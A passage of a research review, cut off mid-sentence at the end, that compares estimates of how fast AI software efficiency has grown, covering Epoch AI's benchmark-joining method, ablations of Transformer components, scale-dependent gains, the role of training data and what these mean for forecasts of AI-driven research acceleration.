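Text-prediction error has an advantage over benchmarks because no model ever predicts text perfectly. Benchmarks saturate as models near the maximum score, often within a year or two. They also can't be used to compare models that are too weak to solve any of the problems. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better.

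Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining benchmarks together, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = *σ*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is two units above the difficulty, 98 per cent at four units above, and 99.8 per cent at six. Each step is a two-unit gain in capability, but the last raises the score by less than two percentage points.

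A single fit estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The scale is fixed by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The published index rescales these values to larger numbers. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates, so the 2025 efficiency figures rest on the older version.

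A fitted scale that gives each model a single number for overall capability explains about 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but it can't describe everything a model does. Anthropic's models tended to score higher than the scale predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several of them scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

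Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so Ho and colleagues (2025) could use a simpler equation than the 2024 paper did:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much adding compute helps when the software stays the same, and *b* measures the quality of the software. The slope was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation contains models of several sizes trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. With that slope, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so software efficiency grew by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

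The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give about fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give about 20-fold. Including the statistical error within each family widens the range to anywhere from no progress to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated *k* from every model with a known compute figure, they got 2.7-fold. When they fitted compute and date together in one equation, they got 20-fold. They suspect that the 2.7-fold estimate is too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so that method attributes some of the gains from software to compute.

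They also tried the first method on the same data, looking for models within a narrow band of capability that used less and less compute. Estimated efficiency gains ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year across the bands, with a median of about tenfold. The estimate was 400-fold for the capability band from 1.2 to 1.5, but only tenfold for the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7. Software progress is unlikely to have differed that much between such similar levels of capability.

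### The recent estimates

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon instead of benchmark scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. From the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families, they estimated that a 1 per cent increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent.

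A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.45, that growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows fourfold, better software has to supply the remaining factor of about 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues, using more detailed data, also estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 37. They advise caution because the elasticity is based on two families of open models.

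Scher applied the first method to models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For most score levels, the compute needed to reach them fell more than tenfold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted towards the levels with better data was about 60-fold. As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, or roughly a 40-fold reduction a year. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

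In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both papers above, reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho guessed that software efficiency was growing about tenfold a year once all training is counted, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, but said that his guess might change from day to day. One piece of evidence is a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests growth of two- to fivefold a year.

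| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text-prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), fitted equation | Capability on the joined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), least compute | Capability on the joined benchmarks | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |
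| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| Scher, overall judgement | Artificial Analysis index, catch-up only | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Capability, counting all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The intervals aren't directly comparable because some are 95 per cent confidence intervals, the last two are personal 80 per cent ranges, and the range for the least-compute method runs from the lowest result to the highest. The 2024 interval has also widened since publication, and Epoch AI now gives it as 1.5- to 64-fold based on updated data.

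All of these results are compatible with software efficiency growing several-fold a year, and so many different approaches are unlikely to agree on that by chance. They are much less useful for distinguishing threefold from tenfold growth. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold a year is about twice the growth of threefold, enough to roughly double *r*.

### How two models can give an absurd rate

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. To turn this comparison into a yearly rate, we raise the compute ratio to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between the releases. With a one-month gap, the result is 5¹², which would imply that software efficiency grew an implausible 244 million-fold a year.

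Ho and colleagues (2025) use the comparison between xAI's Grok 4 and an OpenAI model released a month later as a warning, because the rate of software progress it implies is not credible. OpenAI's software was probably already better than xAI's on the day Grok 4 came out, so the calculation treats a difference between two companies as progress made during one month.

Small errors in compute estimates can also distort the measured rate of efficiency gains. Suppose two models have equally good software, but an outsider estimates the newer model's compute at half its true value. If the models came out a month apart, efficiency appears to grow 2¹², or 4,096-fold, a year. If they came out two years apart, it appears to grow only 1.4-fold a year. Comparisons over long periods are therefore much more trustworthy, but they are hard to find because benchmarks saturate.

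Adding more models to a trend line can still leave its slope unreliable. In Scher's data, the compute needed for a score of 45 fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate is still over 3,000-fold a year. For a score of 50, the main estimate was about twofold a year, but it rose to 26 quadrillion-fold when Scher included models with less certain compute figures, such as Grok 4. Taking the median across score levels keeps such results from dominating the overall estimate, but it doesn't make the individual lines more reliable.

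### Why a falling price is a different quantity

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than most of these estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats that report's most striking example. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as that of computing and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing.

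The 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the table above because it concerns the price of running a model, whereas software efficiency concerns the compute used to train one. A company can train a small model for longer than usual, which uses more training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. The price then falls while software efficiency in training gets worse. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when competition forces companies to accept lower profits, even if nobody has improved the software.

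*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tried to remove these other causes by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Epoch AI's halving time of eight months and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that the three agree closely. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but Gundlach's figure is about the cost of running models and Epoch AI's is about training them, so neither directly confirms the other.

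Prices, like training compute, vary with the chosen score. In an earlier Epoch AI study, the price of matching a past model fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. A forecaster estimating how many AI researchers a company could run would want to know the compute per unit of research, and the price of answering exam questions is only a rough substitute.

### What the data leave out

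Both methods need to know how much compute each model used, but AI companies often don't publish it. This has become a serious problem for recent models, so researchers use outside estimates or drop the model. Dropping models can bias the result. If the first model to reach some score was closed and used little compute, leaving it out makes a model that used more compute appear to be the first. The later fall in compute then looks steeper than it was.

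Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out either, at least in the first method, because it is based on the model that used the least compute. A model is more likely to be selected if its compute has been badly underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis put the efficiency gain at about 200-fold a year, largely because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

In post-training, companies take a model that has been through the long first phase of training and train it further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on how much compute this takes to estimate a trend. Benchmark scores include the benefit of post-training, but compute figures mostly leave out the compute it uses. Suppose an old model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a new one reaches the same score with 10²⁴ in the first phase, which looks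 like a fourfold gain. If the new model's post-training took another 10²⁴, the real gain is only twofold.

Post-training may also have brought large gains that text-prediction error doesn't capture. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. It also lists Anthropic's informal figure of a threefold gain a year from post-training, for which the company gave no reasoning. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute may only have shifted to when the model is used.

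Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency by the usual count, but only because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which the small one couldn't exist.

Whether to exclude distilled models, which learn from more capable ones, depends on the question. Scher includes them, reasoning that future developers will also have existing models to learn from. That is right for predicting how soon a second company can match the first. It is less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve, since copying a more capable model doesn't show how to build a better one. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models from their main analysis and estimated that efficiency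 improved sixfold a year. Including them lowered the estimate to about fivefold, so the choice made little difference. But companies rarely disclose distillation, so some of the models counted as undistilled may have learned from larger ones.

If a company trains a model on material that resembles a benchmark, the model's score can rise much more than its general ability, which makes efficiency seem to improve faster than it has. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks whose results the big AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance.

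That result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a wider bias. Companies may favour whole subjects as well as individual tests, which would raise scores on published and unpublished benchmarks alike. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their training. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speedup, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. An efficiency estimate based on mathematics and coding scores may therefore be accurate for those subjects and too high for others.

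### When companies differ in their software

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) found a problem in the 2024 estimate that better records wouldn't fix. The fitted equation gives every model released on the same date the same software quality, but some companies have better software than others, and a company's software affects how much compute and data it chooses to use.

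If the companies with the best software also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data because data is the only one it includes. It then overestimates the effect of data and underestimates software progress. Whitfill thinks this is plausible, since a company with good engineers is likely to be good at both. The opposite bias is also plausible, because a company with much better software can release the leading model without matching its rivals' data, and so may train on less. The equation then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates software progress.

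Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45 per cent a year. The method's estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much companies' software varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

Experiments that change the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed give one clue that the 2024 fit overestimates the rate of progress. The exponent on data (*q* in the equation above) is about 0.37 in these experiments, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The method divides the time trend by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small overstates that rate ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would have halved about every six years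 instead of every eight months, and software efficiency would have grown by only about 12 per cent a year.

Whitfill presents this as a first pass. Ho and colleagues (2024) had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. Growth of 12 per cent a year is also hard to reconcile with the 44-fold gain in image recognition, or with how far gpt-oss-20b outperforms GPT-3 on the same compute. Even so, Anson Ho has called the objection potentially devastating for the original estimate.

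The 2025 papers avoid part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute within a single family of models, where the software is the same. However, they depend on a few families, all of them open models. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which the researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets. Hernandez and Brown came closer to this in 2020 than most later studies have, because they implemented and trained the models themselves.

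## Which innovations produced the gains

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year in between, GPT-2's methods would need about a million times as much training compute to match the newer ones. Anson Ho, who guessed the tenfold rate in a post for Epoch AI, acknowledged there that such figures look suspicious because the two designs aren't that different. Finding out where the gains came from requires testing the components of the designs separately.

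### From the LSTM to the modern Transformer

Until 2017 most of the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each word, so information from the start of a long passage has to survive hundreds of updates. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on any earlier word. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes attention as a way of handling distant connections that scales well. A Transformer can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips.

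A modern Transformer keeps this basic design but has better components. It represents word order differently (rotary encoding), rescales its internal numbers before each layer instead of after it (pre-normalisation), and uses a different formula inside each layer (an activation function called SwiGLU). Its training steps also shrink on a smoother schedule. Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which split part of the network into many sub-networks and run only a few of them for each word, so the model can be much bigger with little extra computation.

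### Testing the parts one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested these components by ablation. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for its older version, and trained the model again. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same text-prediction error. The ratio is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Most of the gains were small:

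- SwiGLU gave 1.17-fold over the older activation function.
- Rotary encoding gave 1.44-fold over the original way of representing word order.
- Moving the normalisation step to before each layer gave 1.87-fold, and simplifying its formula gave another 1.09-fold.
- Changing the schedule for the size of training steps gave less than 1.05-fold.
- AdamW, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters, gave a little under twofold over the older method it replaced.

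The papers that first proposed such improvements tended to report much larger gains than later papers that tested them alongside others.

If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "retro" Transformer with four old components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be about 3.5 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The 1.33 figure is uncertain, since it comes from fitted curves and the raw training curves give 2.7. Including the step from LSTM to Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, removing one modern component may reduce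 efficiency by more than adding it had increased it.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for three innovations they didn't test. These were twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into units. Multiplying all three by 7.9 gives a gain of about 76-fold. In 2024, Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain from published models, which is about 290 times as large.

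### Two gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. Avoidable error, meaning the error above a floor that no model could get below, scaled as compute to the power of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern Transformer.

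With these exponents, halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a Transformer, so each halving multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. An innovation is *scale-dependent* if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute, as the Transformer's does. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the newer components mostly gave the same modest gain at every size tested.

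The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as big and use only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow at similar rates. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both used the same compute, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data.

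Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using DeepMind's published scaling law. Their formula gives about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake had little effect until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of very expensive runs, which may explain why it lasted two years.

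Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the gains since 2012 are:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The total gain in efficiency is 11.7 doublings, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. The researchers suggest that better data, many small innovations or errors in their exponents might explain the gap.

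The figures have changed between versions of the paper. The current abstract gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, but the body gives 3,360-fold. Accounts of an earlier version, including Ho's, cite a gain of over 20,000-fold for an extrapolation to about 10²³ FLOP.

### Why the trend depends on the starting point

If an innovation's efficiency gain grows with compute, measured software efficiency can keep rising after people stop improving the software. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs. The Transformer is 50 times as efficient as an LSTM at the company's 2018 compute and 500 times as efficient at its 2025 compute. The company's software efficiency has therefore grown tenfold in seven years, or about 39 per cent a year, when measured against an LSTM, but hasn't grown when measured against its own 2018 software.

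Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast researchers are improving today's software needs the second comparison, and historical estimates are closer to the first.

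This could also explain why progress has looked so smooth. The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute has grown fairly steadily since 2010, by four to five times a year, so a single invention from 2017 would appear as a steady yearly gain for as long as companies kept building bigger models. The 2024 estimate can't distinguish such a gain from one produced by a steady supply of new ideas, because its equation assumes that software helps small and large models equally.

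Ho and colleagues make a similar assumption in the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They treat better software as adding the same amount of capability at every level of compute, but they acknowledge that new methods might instead make each increase in compute more valuable. The gain from software would then be larger at high compute, and a single yearly rate would not describe it.

Estimating how much efficiency would have improved had compute stayed the same brings us closer to the contribution of ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* does this with the earlier version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency grew 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for a given error halved every 7 months on the actual path and every 13 months at constant compute. Almost all of the improvement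 at constant compute came from the Transformer.

The gain shrinks further for smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would bring over ten years.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

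The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla had over 2,000 times as many. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to models of 2023 means extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. If the curves still match the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If only the exponents change, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though many of those curves would contradict the measurements.

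The LSTM curve might also understate how much LSTMs improve with scale, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have had little reason to do the same for LSTMs. The experiments also used single-layer LSTMs, which did better than two-layer ones at these sizes but might not in much bigger models. Other evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues compared translation models in 2022 and found little difference between designs in how error falls with more data.

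Other results suggest that the paper misses some scale dependence. It treats mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. If these estimates are right, the example of zero growth above is wrong in its details, because mixture-of-experts models would also pull further ahead of ordinary Transformers as compute grows, but the general point about reference models would still hold.

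Small experiments can hide a useful design. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, an addition to the Transformer that mixes information between neighbouring words. An earlier comparison of 1.3-billion-parameter models had found no clear benefit. With at least ten times as much text and a better dataset, Transformers with Canon layers outperformed those without them in every matched comparison. These results don't separate the effect of the extra text from that of the better dataset, so they aren't clean evidence of scale dependence. They do show that an ablation on a 3.6-million-parameter model can underestimate a component's value.

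Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach's results "show conclusively" that software progress has favoured large scales. They seem right about the direction of the effect for the designs tested, but its size is much less certain. The 3,360-fold figure is best treated as the middle of a range of at least two orders of magnitude.

### The case for data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes most of the gains to better training data. Developers once trained models on largely uncurated web pages. They now use carefully chosen text, exercises written by AI, and worked solutions from paid experts, much of it aimed at the tasks that benchmarks test. Millidge compares the change to tutoring a child from birth for one exam, so that the child does far better on that exam with the same natural ability.

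The best example of gains from better data is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and trained heavily on synthetic text, also do much better than their size and compute would suggest. AI companies are paying a lot for data. The data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about a billion dollars, and Millidge believes most of this came from large AI labs.

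Millidge admits that the post has no detailed evidence and is "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3's dataset is both bigger and better than Llama 2's, so part of Qwen3's advantage comes from extra training. The spending shows that companies expect data to help, but not how much compute the data saves. As a fairer test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

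Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment very close to this. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

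That is much better evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, but the two gains don't multiply to the measured total. Their product is 44-fold, whereas Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gains from data and design may overlap, as Gundlach's components do, so the exact split between them is not very reliable.

The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the simple collection of web pages that preceded it. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming benchmark might have ranked the datasets differently.

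Recipes might also account for more of the gains in a larger experiment. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of model research was to make huge training runs possible by keeping training stable as models grew. An experiment with small models can't detect that benefit. But better data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text without bad text interfering.

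Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this directly. They trained models on unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtered text. Large models that trained for long enough did best with the unfiltered text, and even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. The gain from filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, unlike the gain from the Transformer, which increases.

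However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive would overtake training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, at least a thousand times the compute of today's largest training runs, so filtering probably still helps at current scales. Their result also concerns removing bad web pages, so it provides little evidence about adding new material such as expert solutions, which is a large part of Millidge's case.

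*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data the largest share, in a rough breakdown of one drop in training cost. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did seven years earlier. The post attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the saving is consistent with data having contributed the most.

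The two explanations partly concern different measurements. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for falling text-prediction error, while Millidge is mainly concerned with benchmark scores. Training on a million worked mathematics problems could raise a model's mathematics score without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside text prediction (perplexity is a measure of text-prediction error). Among open reasoning models with the same error before post-training, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. A full account of falling text-prediction error could therefore leave out about half of the progress in capability, though closed models may differ.

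Gundlach's account stops at 2023 and Patel and Han's at 2025, so neither covers the latest gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better data or a new design could each have caused this, and the error figures alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

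Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter, and that neither fully accounts for the measured gains. Better data more easily explains why capabilities improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence better explains the fall in text-prediction error before 2023, since the components that people actually changed helped so little at small scale.

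### What improvement at fixed compute would look like

Human researchers raised software efficiency while their training compute grew every year. The simplest model of self-improvement assumes that AI researchers can keep raising it the same way with a fixed stock of chips. If part of the measured gain came from running existing designs at a larger scale, research alone wouldn't reproduce that part.

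This dependence on larger training runs lowers the estimated returns to research, *r*. Suppose research effort doubled twice while measured efficiency doubled three times, which gives an *r* of 1.5. If one of the three efficiency doublings came only from larger training runs, research produced the other two, and *r* at fixed compute is 1. Epoch AI notes that existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this dependence, so they may heavily overstate what research achieves by itself. The need for larger training runs is separate from the need for computing power to run experiments, because it would remain even if researchers already knew which designs were best.

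Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations for capability, *C*. The usual one is *C* = *A* · *T*, where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is training compute. Their deliberately extreme alternative is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better software raises capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of it. With arbitrary units, the equations give:

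| Software, *A* | Training compute, *T* | Capability if *C* = *A* · *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, software is ten times better than in the second, but capability is the same. On fixed chips, capability can never exceed *T*², however much the software improves. When compute catches up in the fourth row, capability jumps 100-fold because the company can use the software it already had.

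The equation also shows how a forecaster could predict a strong feedback loop where none exists. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes the response of capability to software efficiency. Nobody measures this response well, so Cunningham and colleagues substitute the response to training compute, which scaling laws provide. The substitution fails in the third row, where a 1 per cent increase in compute raises capability by about 2 per cent but a 1 per cent increase in software efficiency has no effect.

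How soon the limit would take effect depends on how far *A* is below *T* today, which nobody has measured. In the first row, software can improve tenfold before further improvement stops helping. If the real gap were a thousandfold, AI researchers could make enormous progress on existing chips before reaching the limit. The real limit is also unlikely to be this sharp, since some innovations help at every scale.

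Cunningham and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for designs that would work better only with more compute than anyone had, and couldn't have tested them. Likewise, if compute stopped growing, or a company told an AI system to improve itself on a fixed set of chips, researchers or the AI system might look for methods that get more out of small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change. In that case, the slow progress at fixed compute would reflect what researchers chose to look for rather than how much they could have found.

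This is plausible, but university researchers have always had small budgets and good reason to look for such methods. The modest gains at small scale are some evidence that such methods are hard to find. Ho similarly asks why nobody has found these innovations already, but allows that a very large number of highly capable AI researchers might succeed. The evidence would be stronger if universities had put as much effort into their search as the large companies put into theirs.

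Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress at fixed compute would be slower too. But each increase in compute may also make a new set of algorithms worth using. If AI takes over research when training runs have reached 10³² FLOP, it might find many improvements that were useless at 10²⁷, and we could learn little about how many from the historical record. Large scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute, so noticing that it was better would take less skill.

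If Millidge is right about data, AI researchers may be able to avoid much of the training-compute bottleneck. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data gave a 12-fold gain without more compute. Patel and Han also report a comment from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different datasets and keeping the datasets that work. But most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

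New data could prolong the gains. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but AI systems could help design new tasks for models to practise on in post-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that models would need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

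## Estimates of the returns to research effort

To estimate *r*, forecasters need a growth rate for software efficiency, a record of how much research went in, and a method for comparing the two. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried four methods on a chess program, four other kinds of software and the US economy. Their estimates of *r* run from about 0.25 to 3.5, and for chess the choice of method alone changes the estimate threefold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their study the most detailed on the returns to software research but considers the evidence inconclusive.

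### Four methods and what each one needs

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, which requires only two averages. But this assumes that efficiency and effort have both grown steadily. Suppose a team of fixed size makes its software 30 per cent more efficient in a year. Its effort hasn't grown, so the division gives an infinite *r*, even if the team is working through a stock of easy improvements that will soon run out.

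Linear regression uses the ups and downs from one period to the next. Taking logarithms of the Jones law gives:

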